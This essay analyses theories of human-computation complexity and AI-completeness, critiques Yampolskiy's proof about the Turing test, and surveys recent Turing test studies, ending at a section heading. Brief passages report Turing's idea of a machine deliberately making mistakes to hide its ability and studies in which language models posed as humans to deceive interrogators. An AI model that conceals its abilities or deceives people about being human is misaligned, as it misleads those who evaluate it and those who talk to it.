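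Later summaries credit Shahaf and Amir with the pair ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩ for reading printed text, meaning that the human answers a fixed number of questions however long the text is, and the machine's work grows as some power of the text's length. A machine could reach such a pair by sorting the printed characters into groups by shape and asking the human to name one example from each group. A page of 3,000 characters might contain 80 different shapes, and a whole book in the same typeface would contain few more. But the machine could also give the human the whole book as one question, and the human entry would still be O(1). The pair is informative about reading only if the model limits the length of a question or counts the time the human takes to answer it.

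### A conversation with a human who forgets

A human-assisted machine can take the Turing test by forwarding each of the judge's messages to its human and returning the reply. Suppose the judge sends n sentences, each gets a one-sentence reply, and no sentence exceeds a fixed length.

If the human remembers the conversation, the machine passes on one sentence at a time. It asks n questions and copies a number of sentences proportional to n, so the pair is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩. A standard oracle has no memory, however, and its answer depends only on the question on the tape. A message such as "Why do you think so?" has no sensible answer without the rest of the conversation, so the machine must keep a transcript and send all of it every time. The first question contains one sentence. The second contains the first sentence, the reply to it and the new sentence, which makes three. The third contains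 five, and the i-th contains 2i − 1. The total over the conversation is

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

When the judge sends 20 sentences, the machine sends the human 400 instead of 20. It still asks only n questions, so the pair becomes ⟨O(n), O(n²)⟩. If the human's time is proportional to the length of what they read, the human entry grows too, and the pair is ⟨O(n²), O(n²)⟩. At five seconds a sentence, the human's reading time rises from under two minutes to 33. Later summaries of Shahaf and Amir's paper report these three pairs for the Turing test.

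The higher complexity comes partly from the method. The machine could ask the human to add a short summary of the conversation to every reply, and send only that summary with the next sentence. The questions would then stay about the same length, and both entries would return to O(n). This works as long as a summary of fixed length preserves whatever the judge might bring up again. A judge who asks in the twentieth round for the exact wording of the first could expose the machine.

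An oracle that decides languages answers only yes or no, but the judge in a Turing test expects a sentence. The machine can build one from many yes-or-no answers, using the same technique that found the largest independent set. It asks whether some acceptable reply begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, keeps narrowing the choice to one letter, and then moves on to the next. Each character takes about five questions, so a reply of 100 characters takes about 500. O-notation ignores this constant factor, so the human entry is still O(n) for a human who remembers, even though the human answers about 500 questions instead of replying to the judge once.

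### Reductions between problems

Classifying problems in this model also requires a way to compare them. Yampolskiy reports that Shahaf and Amir reduce understanding written language to understanding speech. The machine uses text-to-speech software to convert the text into sound, then passes it to a solver for speech. Understanding speech is therefore at least as hard as understanding written language, apart from the work of conversion.

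Converting the text to speech uses only machine time. Suppose the conversion takes t(n) steps on a text of length n, and the speech solver asks a human q(m) questions on an input of length m, where q never decreases. The converted input has length at most t(n), so the combined method asks at most q(t(n)) questions. The human's time may still change, because listening to a text usually takes longer than reading it. A reduction can therefore keep the number of questions the same while changing how much work the human does.

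A reduction between problems that humans can solve is informative only if it works without asking the human. If it could ask, it could solve the original instance itself, as an exponential-time reduction between NP problems can, and nearly every such problem would reduce to every other.

The text-to-speech reduction connects only two problems, so it does not prove completeness. Yampolskiy credits Shahaf and Amir with conjecturing that commonsense planning, speech understanding and judging a Turing test are AI-complete.

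### The Human Oracle Model

In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (2014), Crouser, Hescott and Chang used their Human Oracle Model to compare several well-known systems that combine people with programs. The model treats the human's contribution as a series of queries to an oracle. In 2017, Crouser and colleagues applied the model to security software. They surveyed 71 papers from a conference on visualisation for cybersecurity and found 45 whose main contribution was a system. Most of these were either monitoring systems, in which an analyst confirms or rejects what the machine flags, or triage systems, in which the analyst also acts on the genuine alerts, for example by isolating part of a network.

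Their triage model has a machine examine k samples of data and raise an alert on a fraction a of them. The analyst spends time C₁ deciding whether an alert is genuine. If it is, they look through s streams of data for the cause, at a cost of C₂ per stream. With f for the share of alerts that are false, the human effort is

Φ_H = k · a · (C₁ + (1 − f) · C₂ · s),

and the machine effort is k times the cost of checking one sample. To see how this works, take 10,000 samples, alerts on 2% of them, one minute to judge each alert, nine false alarms in ten, and 30 streams at half a minute each. The analyst spends 200 minutes judging alerts and 300 minutes searching for the causes of the 20 genuine ones. Halving the number of false alarms would save 90 minutes. Software that narrowed the search from 30 streams to ten would save 200, even though the false alarms are the more obvious nuisance.

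The formula doesn't account for attacks that the machine misses. A machine that never raised an alert would require no human effort, so the comparison is fair only between systems that catch the same attacks. Another of the paper's formulas, for a person searching documents without help, multiplies the time needed to judge a document's relevance by the time needed to decide whether to stop searching, which gives a result in minutes squared. The two times should be added. A searcher who needs q relevant documents, when a fraction P of the collection is relevant, looks at about q/P documents and decides about q times whether to stop.

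A larger limitation, which Crouser and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can measure how hard a person works to answer a question, so the model "only tells us how many times the human is working". It can compare two monitoring systems that ask the same kind of question, but not one that asks people to spot anomalies with one that asks them to write reports. The researchers had begun an online experiment, with a target of 1,000 participants, to estimate this effort and see how it changes as people tire.

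Another difficulty, raised in a 2013 chapter by Crouser, Ottley and Chang, is that a person may need to ask a clarifying question before answering. An oracle has only the question on its tape. The machine could treat "Which Paris do you mean?" as an answer and then send a fuller question, but that reply is neither yes nor no, so the human would no longer be deciding a language.

### When the attacker can ask a human too

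Cryptographers can slow an attacker by making the attack require human effort. *Mitigating Dictionary Attacks* (2006), by Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, addresses the theft of an encrypted disk whose owner chose a weak password. A thief's program can try millions of likely passwords without contacting anyone. In their scheme, the disk also holds many puzzles that presumably only people can solve, and the password determines which of them the user must solve. The encryption key depends on both the password and the solutions. The owner solves a few puzzles, while the thief needs human help to test guess after guess. But the thief never has to solve the same puzzle twice, so the number of puzzles on the disk limits the human work the attack requires.

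*Cryptography Using Captcha Puzzles* (Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2013) follows that work in representing access to a human as an oracle H. Honest parties and attackers can both send H a puzzle and receive the solution in one step. A program G, which has no access to H, generates each puzzle together with its solution. If a message is not a puzzle, H returns a special symbol. H therefore has one definite task, and its definition does not need to specify which human it represents.

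Their definition of hardness is also stricter than the 2003 one. G takes a number k that sets the size of the puzzles. For every polynomial-time program without access to H, the chance of solving a puzzle must be negligible, meaning it falls faster than one over any power of k. Von Ahn and colleagues required only that no current program succeed, because they regarded the brain as a program. If people could solve puzzles of every size quickly and the brain were an efficient program, no puzzle could meet the stricter condition. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues accept that not every CAPTCHA fits their definition, but argue that cryptographic proofs need a definition of this form.

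Suppose an attacking program receives one of two random puzzles and solves it with the help of H. A CAPTCHA is human-extractable if someone who sees the program's questions to H, and who also has human help, can tell which puzzle it received. The human help is necessary because the program might alter the puzzle before sending it. Earlier proofs considered only attackers who sent puzzles to the human unaltered, which is unrealistic because CAPTCHAs are easy to alter. Human-extractable puzzles allow a proof that covers every polynomial-time attacker.

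One application is a commitment scheme, in which one party fixes a bit, 0 or 1, without revealing it and cannot change it later. In outline, the receiver creates two puzzles, numbered 0 and 1, and the committer uses a protocol to get the one whose number matches their bit. The protocol hides this choice from the receiver and doesn't let the committer see the other puzzle. The committer solves their puzzle with human help and commits to the solution using an ordinary commitment scheme. Anyone who could see the committer's questions to H would know which puzzle they had, and so their bit. A security proof can use this to recover the bit without the usual step of rewinding the committer to an earlier state and running the protocol again. Such proofs are useful when many protocols run at the same time, because rewinding one would disturb the others.

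Whether security is possible can depend on who sees the questions put to H. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues consider a demanding standard under which a protocol must stay secure alongside any other activity, modelled as an "environment". They show that secure protocols exist for every task computable in polynomial time if the environment can reach H only through the attacker, so that its questions are available to the security proof. If the environment can question H privately, such protocols are impossible for most tasks. H gives the same answers with the same effort in both cases, and a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩ would not distinguish them.

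### An AI model in place of the human

*AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) replaces the human oracle with a set of AI models, such as language and image models, which a conventional program consults. The program receives a task and, optionally, reference material that it treats as true. It breaks the task into smaller ones, writes a question for each, and checks every answer before deciding what to ask next.

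One of Wang's examples is judging which American school grade, from 3 to 12, an article suits. The researchers used 1,654 articles from an online library and fine-tuned separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify an article's genre, estimate its grade within each group of genres, and decide which of two articles is harder. The program starts at the estimated grade, compares the article with known examples from that grade, and moves up or down until the comparisons settle. Wang reports an accuracy of over 65%, compared with about 50% for the best previous method.

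The checks are necessary because a language model is not an oracle in the sense of complexity theory. It may answer the same question differently each time, and nothing guarantees that any of its answers is right. In Wang's scheme, the reference material supplies the standard of correctness, but Wang allows that material to be empty, in which case the program has nothing independent to compare the answers with. In another of his examples, a model proposes a radiation plan for a brain tumour and a neurosurgeon's feedback guides the revisions. Here the human judges answers instead of producing them. Theorists who study debate between AI systems have since modelled that kind of judgement as an oracle whose answers are partly random.

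When a language model replaces the human, the n² sentences of the Turing test count towards the machine's entry in Shahaf and Amir's pair, because programs that call a model commonly resend the conversation so far with each request. The human's entry for that part of the task falls to zero. The pair is therefore a reasonable measure of automation, but its O-notation shows only changes in the rate of growth. If software handles 99% of a stream and passes the rest to an analyst, the analyst's work falls a hundredfold, yet Φ_H is O(k) before and after. The formulas in the Human Oracle Model keep the constants, so they show this reduction.

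### Which questions, and whose answers?

All these measures depend on H, the set of languages that the human decides, and Shahaf and Amir's definitions take H as given. In some of the examples, something other than the human determines the right answer. The threshold w fixes every label in the sorting problem, and the program that generates a CAPTCHA also generates its solution. Nothing similar determines which replies to a judge in the Turing test are acceptable. People disagree about them, and the same person may answer differently at different times.

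The third version of the human makes this a practical difficulty. If a human is right with probability 0.9, the right answers must come from somewhere other than that human. If people's answers instead define the language, the person whose answers define it is right by definition, and p matters only when someone else answers. We could then define the oracle by pooling what all humans can do or by averaging their answers, as Yampolskiy does, but these choices can produce different languages.

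The complexity pair of a problem depends on the choice of human, even when the inputs and correct answers stay the same. For example, a machine might have to decide whether an X-ray shows a small fracture. If H represents a radiologist, the machine passes on the image and the human effort is one question. If H represents an adult without medical training, the machine may have to ask many questions about shapes and shadows, and perhaps no set of such questions is enough.

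## Is the Turing test provably AI-complete?

Shahaf and Amir conjectured that certain problems were AI-complete but did not prove that any were. Yampolskiy claimed the first such proof, for the Turing test, in the 2012 paper that restates their human oracles. He gave the Turing test the role that satisfiability plays in the theory of NP, as the problem from which later hardness proofs start.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he thought the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Turing Test* recounts. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often guess wrong.

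### A union of all minds

Yampolskiy defines an oracle called HumanBest, which takes one string of symbols, returns another, and can compute any function that some human mind can compute. If one living person can read a dead language, HumanBest can read it. A second oracle, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds as their number grows towards infinity. A computer may convert the data into a form that people can take in, for example by playing a video file, but may not help with the problem itself, because the oracle would then have the computer's abilities as well as the human's.

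Neither definition of the human oracle is complete. One averages people's answers, but sentences have no average, and Yampolskiy suggests using some other pooled answer where a question is ambiguous. The other, HumanBest, has to return one string even when minds disagree, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. The rule could be to choose a mind whose answer is right, but that requires a standard of correctness separate from the oracle.

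The other definitions follow those for NP. An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem Turing-reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it. It is AI-easy if it Turing-reduces to some AI problem. Every problem in P is AI-easy, since the machine can solve it without using the oracle. Yampolskiy repeated the theory in a book chapter, *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013).

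### The proof and the reductions that follow from it

Yampolskiy first argues that the Turing test is an AI problem because it requires human-like performance, which the human oracle has by definition. He then reduces an arbitrary AI problem to the test, treating the problem's instances as strings that encode questions and its solutions as strings that encode answers. The reduction puts the question to the test-taker during a Turing test and reads the reply as the solution. Copying the question takes time proportional to its length, so the reduction is fast. He adds that one could in theory build a "complete" Turing test with one question from every problem that people can solve.

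The Turing test reduces to question answering, because a program with a question-answering solver can turn each of the judge's statements into a question and reply with the solver's answer. Yampolskiy notes that the questions must be able to carry information from earlier in the conversation. He thought machines of the time could already solve the problem without this condition, and cited IBM's Watson, which did well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Question answering in turn reduces to speech understanding through text-to-speech software, the same conversion that Shahaf and Amir used. The claim that all AI problems reduce to question answering and to speech understanding therefore rests on the claim that they all reduce to the Turing test.

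### Programming and the AGI-hard problems

Yampolskiy defines programming as the task of turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets all its requirements, including unstated ones. A student asked to write a game of tic-tac-toe, for example, knows without being told that the computer should not take an hour over each move. To reduce the Turing test to programming, one requests a program for each statement by the judge that responds as an average human would, and then runs it. Programming is therefore AI-hard if the Turing test is AI-complete. Yampolskiy argues that programming is not itself an AI problem, because people cannot solve every instance, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody was known to be able to do.

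The argument depends on how Yampolskiy words his definitions. People cannot answer every question either, but he defines question answering as answering at the level of a human, which excludes the questions people cannot answer. If he defined programming as writing code at the level of a human programmer, it would be an AI problem too, and AI-complete by his own reduction. His example is also out of date, since people have now built programs that interrogators take for human. In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012), he lists writing a program that simulates human-level intelligence as an example of an AI-complete CAPTCHA, but notes that it is currently too hard for people, which means it fails the first condition of his definition of AI-completeness.

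*A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz, 2010) classifies problems differently, according to their relevance to artificial general intelligence (AGI). As Yampolskiy summarises the scheme, a problem is AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem. The scheme treats all other problems as of no interest to AGI researchers.

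Yampolskiy's class contains everything that people can solve, down to adding two digits, whereas a problem is AGI-bound only if solving it requires human-level intelligence. That is closer to what people usually mean by "AI-complete", but it is much harder to establish. Anyone can show that a problem is in Yampolskiy's class by finding a person who solves it. To show that a problem is AGI-bound, someone would have to rule out every narrow program that might solve it, and narrow programs have surprised people before, as they did in chess. Demasi and colleagues mention translation as a typical hard problem. Whether it is still AGI-bound depends on whether the language models that now do it have human-level intelligence, which the classification was supposed to help determine.

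### A system that says "I don't know"

Yampolskiy's central proof assumes that a reply good enough to pass the test is also the correct answer, but passing requires only a reply that a judge would think a person wrote.

Suppose only one scholar can read a certain ancient script, and the problem is to say whether an inscription records a sale or a marriage. This is an AI problem, because HumanBest can do whatever the scholar can. The reduction types the inscription into a Turing test and asks what it records. The human participant, a volunteer who cannot read the script, replies "no idea, sorry", and the system replies "I don't know". These replies do not help the judge tell the two apart, so the system passes. The reduction then returns "I don't know", which is wrong for every inscription.

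Rephrasing the question does not help, because the system can pass without knowing the script, and no series of questions can extract knowledge it lacks. So if the test compares the machine with ordinary people, the theorem itself is false, unless a program could read the script in polynomial time without the system's help.

Knowing the answer can even make a system fail. Suppose one person in a million can read the script, while the system always can. If a judge receives a correct reading, the odds are a million to one that it came from the system. Turing wrote in his 1950 paper that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to hide its ability, and the respondent in his sample dialogue takes about 30 seconds over an addition and gets it wrong.

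A defender of the proof could require the system not just to pass but to reproduce the whole range of human replies in the right proportions. It would then give the specialist's reading once in a million times, but ordinary guesses would hide it. If one person in a hundred guesses, half of them "sale" and half "marriage", a million replies contain about 10,000 guesses and one informed answer. The gap between the "sale" and "marriage" totals varies by about 100 through chance alone. The informed answers would match the chance variation only after about ten billion replies, when both would be about 10,000, so no judge could check that the system had the proportions right.

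### The best human and an ordinary one

The inscription is a problem for the proof because Yampolskiy does not use the same human standard throughout. He uses HumanBest to define which problems count as AI problems, but the Turing test compares the machine with whoever is at the other terminal. His reduction to programming explicitly requires replies like those of an average human. The same mismatch affects question answering. A solver that matched the best human on every question would read the inscription, explain a rare disease and prove a difficult theorem within a few minutes, so the judge would know that it was not a person.

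Using HumanBest throughout would make the theory consistent, but the machine would then compete against the best person in the world for each question. No single person could fill that role, and ordinary people would fail the test.

Using HumanAverage throughout makes "I don't know" the right answer about the inscription, because it is the most common human answer. The reduction then works, but only because the problem has become trivial. The class of AI problems would also lose most problems that require special training, such as reading X-rays.

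### One question or many

The definition of AI-completeness requires a polynomial-time algorithm that converts any AI problem into the complete one, which sounds like a many-one reduction. But Yampolskiy says in the proof that the conversion happens "via Turing reduction", and his definition of AI-hardness also uses Turing reductions. The reduction from the Turing test to question answering is a Turing reduction because it calls the solver once for each of the judge's statements, and later statements depend on earlier replies. It would not satisfy the definition of AI-completeness if that definition required a many-one reduction.

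Yampolskiy lists word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, among the problems he thinks are probably AI-complete. A solver returns only a meaning, such as "river bank" or "money bank", and not a reply to a judge, but a Turing reduction can use it to answer other questions. One example is the text "Anna goes to the river bank if whales are mammals and to the money bank if they are fish. The bank she goes to is old." Anyone who correctly identifies the last "bank" has also answered whether whales are mammals or fish. A program could build a whole reply from such answers, letter by letter, as it can with a human who answers only yes or no. So if the solver handles texts like this one, disambiguation is at least as hard as conversation under Turing reductions. The same method does not give a many-one reduction.

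Polynomial-time reductions of either kind would also stop being useful if AI problems had polynomial-time algorithms, because almost every AI problem would then be AI-complete. Yampolskiy draws a diagram of the case in which the AI problems and the AI-complete problems are the same, but doesn't discuss how polynomial-time algorithms could lead to it.

### Chess and the length of a conversation

Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. A position, including details such as whose turn it is, can therefore be described in fewer than 250 bits, enough for about 50 letters at five bits each.

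If limited capacity keeps chess from being AI-complete, it also rules out a Turing test of limited length. A judge who types 40 words a minute for five minutes produces about 1,200 characters, or some 6,000 bits, which is about 25 times as much as a chess position holds but still a fixed amount. The judge could not type in a 300-page book and ask what motivates its main character, although people can answer such questions.

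Letting the conversation run for as long as necessary does not by itself distinguish it from chess, because chess can be enlarged too. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on boards of arbitrary size requires exponential time, and that enlarged chess can encode a very large class of problems. The difference between chess and conversation must therefore come from what people can do, since nobody plays perfectly on a board with a thousand squares a side.

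### Possible repairs

If the judge accepted only correct answers, the reduction would be valid, but as trivial as the one for PIX, since the test would consist of the problems themselves. The judge would also need a way to check answers to every AI problem, and only the scholar can check an answer about the inscription. Ordinary people would fail the test. The test would have to exclude questions that people answer differently, such as how to comfort a friend, because they have no single correct answer.

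A predictable judge causes another difficulty. Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, represents the interrogator, the person and the machine as Turing machines. He proves that if the interrogator and the person both follow algorithms, some machine can pass while ignoring the questions. It simulates the entire test, with the person's program playing both the person and the machine, and gives the answers that the program would give. If a reduction put its own question to this machine, it would get the next scripted answer. Chutchev also proves that no algorithm can construct such a machine for every interrogator and person, so the result does not provide a general method of cheating. But passing against one predictable judge need not imply anything about the machine's answers to other questions.

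In an interactive proof, the checker avoids this by choosing questions at random. In 2007 Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, interpreted the Turing test as an interactive proof. If a respondent without the required ability has at most an even chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its chance of answering 20 in a row is below one in a million. Shieber combines this kind of statistical argument with a limit on how much information a physical system can store, which excludes machines that look up every reply in a table.

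This repair gives up certainty, which matters little in practice. The larger problem is that a pass is evidence only about the kinds of questions the judge is likely to ask. A judge who picks topics that ordinary people discuss will almost never ask about the inscription, whereas completeness covers every AI problem. The judge must also be able to recognise a good answer. Yampolskiy's CAPTCHA proposal has the same limitation. An inventor proves that they have built a human-level AI by having it describe, say, 100 billion images in two minutes, more than all of humanity could manage, and human graders then check a random sample. If one description in ten were bad, a sample of 50 would miss the fault only about 0.5% of the time. But the graders can check only whether a description is what they would expect from a person.

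Hernández-Orallo (2020) argues for a more radical change, in which machines replace humans both as the standard for comparison and as judges. That would remove the question of which human to imitate, but it would also remove the human oracle, so AI problems would need a new definition.

### What happened when people ran the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a controlled version of the three-party test and reported it in 2025. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), 284 people each took part in eight rounds, randomly assigned as interrogator or human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system in a split-screen window for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

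According to the abstract, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its rounds and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, when each was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. They chose GPT-4o in 21% of its rounds and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, in 23%. GPT-4o knows far more than ELIZA and did no better, so knowledge cannot explain why some systems passed and others failed.

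GPT-4.5's score of 73% is too high for a perfect imitation, which interrogators would have chosen as the human half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine in 73% of those rounds. Interrogators noticed differences between GPT-4.5 and the human participants, but took them as signs that GPT-4.5 was human.

Two earlier studies had one witness at a time instead of two. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-4 with its best instructions passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for people. Participants based their verdicts mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found a pass rate of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people, so judges in both studies took about a third of the real people for machines.

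The three-party result has since had some support in another language. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final identifications in 36 games and were undecided in three. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model met the criterion they had set in advance. The sample is small, however. The share of correct verdicts minus the share of incorrect ones was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. A system meets the criterion if the result does not differ significantly from chance, a condition that is easier to meet with fewer games.

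Judges did better in other settings. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished AI systems from humans with 72% accuracy. The systems had no special training for the task, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models that judged the same dialogues averaged 45%, so replacing the human judge with a current model would change the test considerably. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a public game with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot.

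*Who are you?* also points out that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from Turing's prediction for the year 2000. His criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they are in a game where a man pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen and the Finnish researchers instead compared their results with chance.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and estimating colours, with 37 AI agents and 1,916 human judges. In these studies "the Turing test" covers many different tasks, so anyone stating a completeness theorem would have to specify which of them it is about.

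### What a pass implies

If Yampolskiy's theorem held for the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed, anyone could use GPT-4.5 to solve every problem that any human can solve, just by copying out the question. That is not credible, since the best model that Liu and colleagues tested failed nearly all of the CAPTCHA puzzles that people solved easily. Liu and colleagues designed the puzzles to defeat AI agents, but the theorem would still have to cover them, because people can solve them.

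A defender could reply that the theorem concerns a longer test, with expert judges and no time limit. If so, nobody has yet run that test, and the published pass rates are irrelevant to AI-completeness.

Even a valid theorem would be limited in what it shows, because its class contains only problems that humans can solve. Yampolskiy later argued in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine can match people without being generally intelligent. On that view, a system that passed an AI-complete test would have human-level intelligence, but the test would not show whether it could solve problems beyond human ability.

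Without the theorem, a pass is evidence of what the test measures directly, the ability to chat with a stranger for a few minutes and seem human. Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of natural communication and deception, and warn that systems with this ability could have widespread social consequences. Only further testing can show whether the same system can also plan a journey or interpret an X-ray. Failing is just as hard to interpret, because a system can give itself away by writing long messages or by knowing too much.

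## Do asymptotic reductions say anything about problems of human size?

A claim about polynomial time concerns inputs that grow without limit, but a person can read only a limited amount. Someone who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would read about seven billion words, or some 200 billion bits at five bits a letter. They could therefore take in only finitely many instances of any problem. A program could store the right answer to each of these instances in a table and look it up. Because the inputs have a maximum length, the program's running time has a fixed limit, so the problem restricted to these instances is in P.

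The size of the table does not count against the program, because complexity theorists fix the program first and then ask how its running time grows with the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists axioms for efficient computation based on those Alan Cobham proposed in 1965. The first counts as efficiently computable every function that is nonzero on only finitely many inputs.

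Yampolskiy's definition calls a problem AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem that people can solve converts into it in polynomial time. Yampolskiy excluded chess because a standard board holds a limited amount of information, but so does anything that has to fit into a human life. Problems of human size therefore have finitely many instances, and a program can convert them with a lookup table. Suppose only one scholar can read a set of inscriptions, each of which records a sale or a marriage. To reduce the problem of classifying them to the question of whether a number is even, a program looks up the inscription in its table and outputs 2 for a sale and 3 for a marriage. The same method works for any problem with finitely many instances, so every AI problem with at least one yes instance and one no instance is AI-complete under this definition.

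### A table that holds a conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined programmers who list every sensible hour-long typed conversation. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the list had done all the thinking.

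Aaronson uses a similar table against Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. People usually judge one another to be conscious within seconds, and Aaronson sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on what they exchange first, about half a billion times what the lifelong reader takes in. A table of every possible history of such a conversation, with the person's next action beside each, would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. The claim that no program could pass the test must therefore be a claim about computing resources. Penrose saw this difficulty and replied that a computer might match people by chance without any understanding. Aaronson answers that this replaces the test of performance with a judgement about the machine's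 inner workings.

Even a short conversation needs an impossibly large table. The judge in a five-minute test types about 1,200 characters, or 6,000 bits. The table needs an entry for everything the judge might type, which is 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. It needs no extra entries for the machine's side of the conversation, because the table fixes the replies. Most of the inputs are gibberish, which we can leave out if the judge sticks to English. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit of information per character, which leaves 2¹²⁰⁰ plausible inputs, or about 10³⁶¹. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. All the data storage in the world is roughly 10²² bytes, and at 100 bytes a reply it would hold 10²⁰ replies, enough for a judge who types one sentence of about a dozen words.

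People would also have to write the table's 10³⁶¹ replies beforehand. Shahaf and Amir's measure of human and machine effort leaves out this work because it counts only effort spent after the program starts. On this measure, the table scores ⟨0, O(1)⟩, since it makes no human queries and takes a fixed number of steps.

### Why the rate of growth could still matter

Aaronson's argument depends on conversations being finite, which seems to leave no role for asymptotic analysis. He doubts that the Turing test can sensibly be extended to conversations of any length, because human conversational capacity is limited. To the extent that it can, he wants to know how fast the resources needed to pass grow with length. A lookup table doubles in size with every extra bit the judge may send, while a compact program's work might grow only as n or n² for n bits.

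A sceptic could conjecture that no program does much better than the table, so that any program that can pass a test of length n needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with n. Aaronson thinks Penrose should have said this. The conjecture is not trivially false, but Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it. He also thinks there would be little hope of proving it even if it were true, since nobody has yet proved that P differs from NP. He reports a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which a compact program exists but finding it takes exponential resources.

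Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still maintain that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because people are complex systems and we cannot generate a model that captures their behaviour. A finite table does not refute this, because their argument concerns models that people can produce for open-ended environments. Their claim is therefore about what can be achieved with the means available. For a test of any fixed length, it requires a lower bound on the resources needed to pass, and Aaronson points out that nobody knows how to prove one.

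The hardness that complexity theorists study is also mostly the wrong kind for this debate. Aaronson stresses that the problems they call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers. For example, nobody factors long numbers better than a machine does. Showing that a task is NP-hard therefore gives no reason to think people have an advantage at it.

Aaronson describes two ways in which people might have an advantage over programs. Writing great poetry could be a task that neither reduces to the NP-complete problems nor is reducible from them. In that case no efficient program could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, a poem would be its own short proof and writing one would be a problem in NP. Alternatively, people could be better only at instances with a pattern. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one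 in each, whereas the satisfiability programs Aaronson had in mind, given this problem as a formula, try one placement after another for an exponential number of steps. In both cases the sceptic would still have to show that no efficient program could ever do as well.

*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains unbroken. If that description is accurate, a problem's asymptotic worst-case class is a poor guide to whether the instances people care about are hard.

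### When a program can replace the human

Suppose people's problems had instances of every length. The human oracle would then pose a different difficulty, because either some polynomial-time program can simulate the human or none can.

If a polynomial-time machine can simulate the human oracle, the oracle adds nothing, because the machine can run the simulation instead of asking and its total running time stays polynomial. The problems that Yampolskiy calls AI-easy, which Turing-reduce to problems that people can solve, are then exactly the problems in P. Nearly every AI problem is again AI-complete, for the same reason as with the table.

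"AI-complete" can be meaningful only if we assume that people solve problems that no efficient program can solve. But the definitions were supposed to explain why some problems are hard for machines, and this assumption takes that difficulty for granted.

The premise is also hard to reconcile with an ordinary view of the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one step per synapse per millisecond were enough to simulate it, simulating a second of thought would take 10¹⁷ steps. O-notation ignores fixed factors like this one, so a person who answers in polynomial time could be simulated in polynomial time. To keep the premise, one must deny that brains can be simulated in a fixed number of steps per second of thought, or allow people more than polynomial time to answer.

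A theory can be worthwhile even if it rests on an unproved assumption, as the theory of NP-completeness rests on the assumption that P differs from NP. But that assumption is well supported. Researchers have proved that thousands of NP-complete problems reduce to one another, so decades of failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them are evidence about them all. AI problems have no comparable network of proven reductions. And if each AI problem has finitely many instances, it is false that no polynomial-time program can solve them, because a lookup table of the answers is such a program.

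### Can the definitions be repaired?

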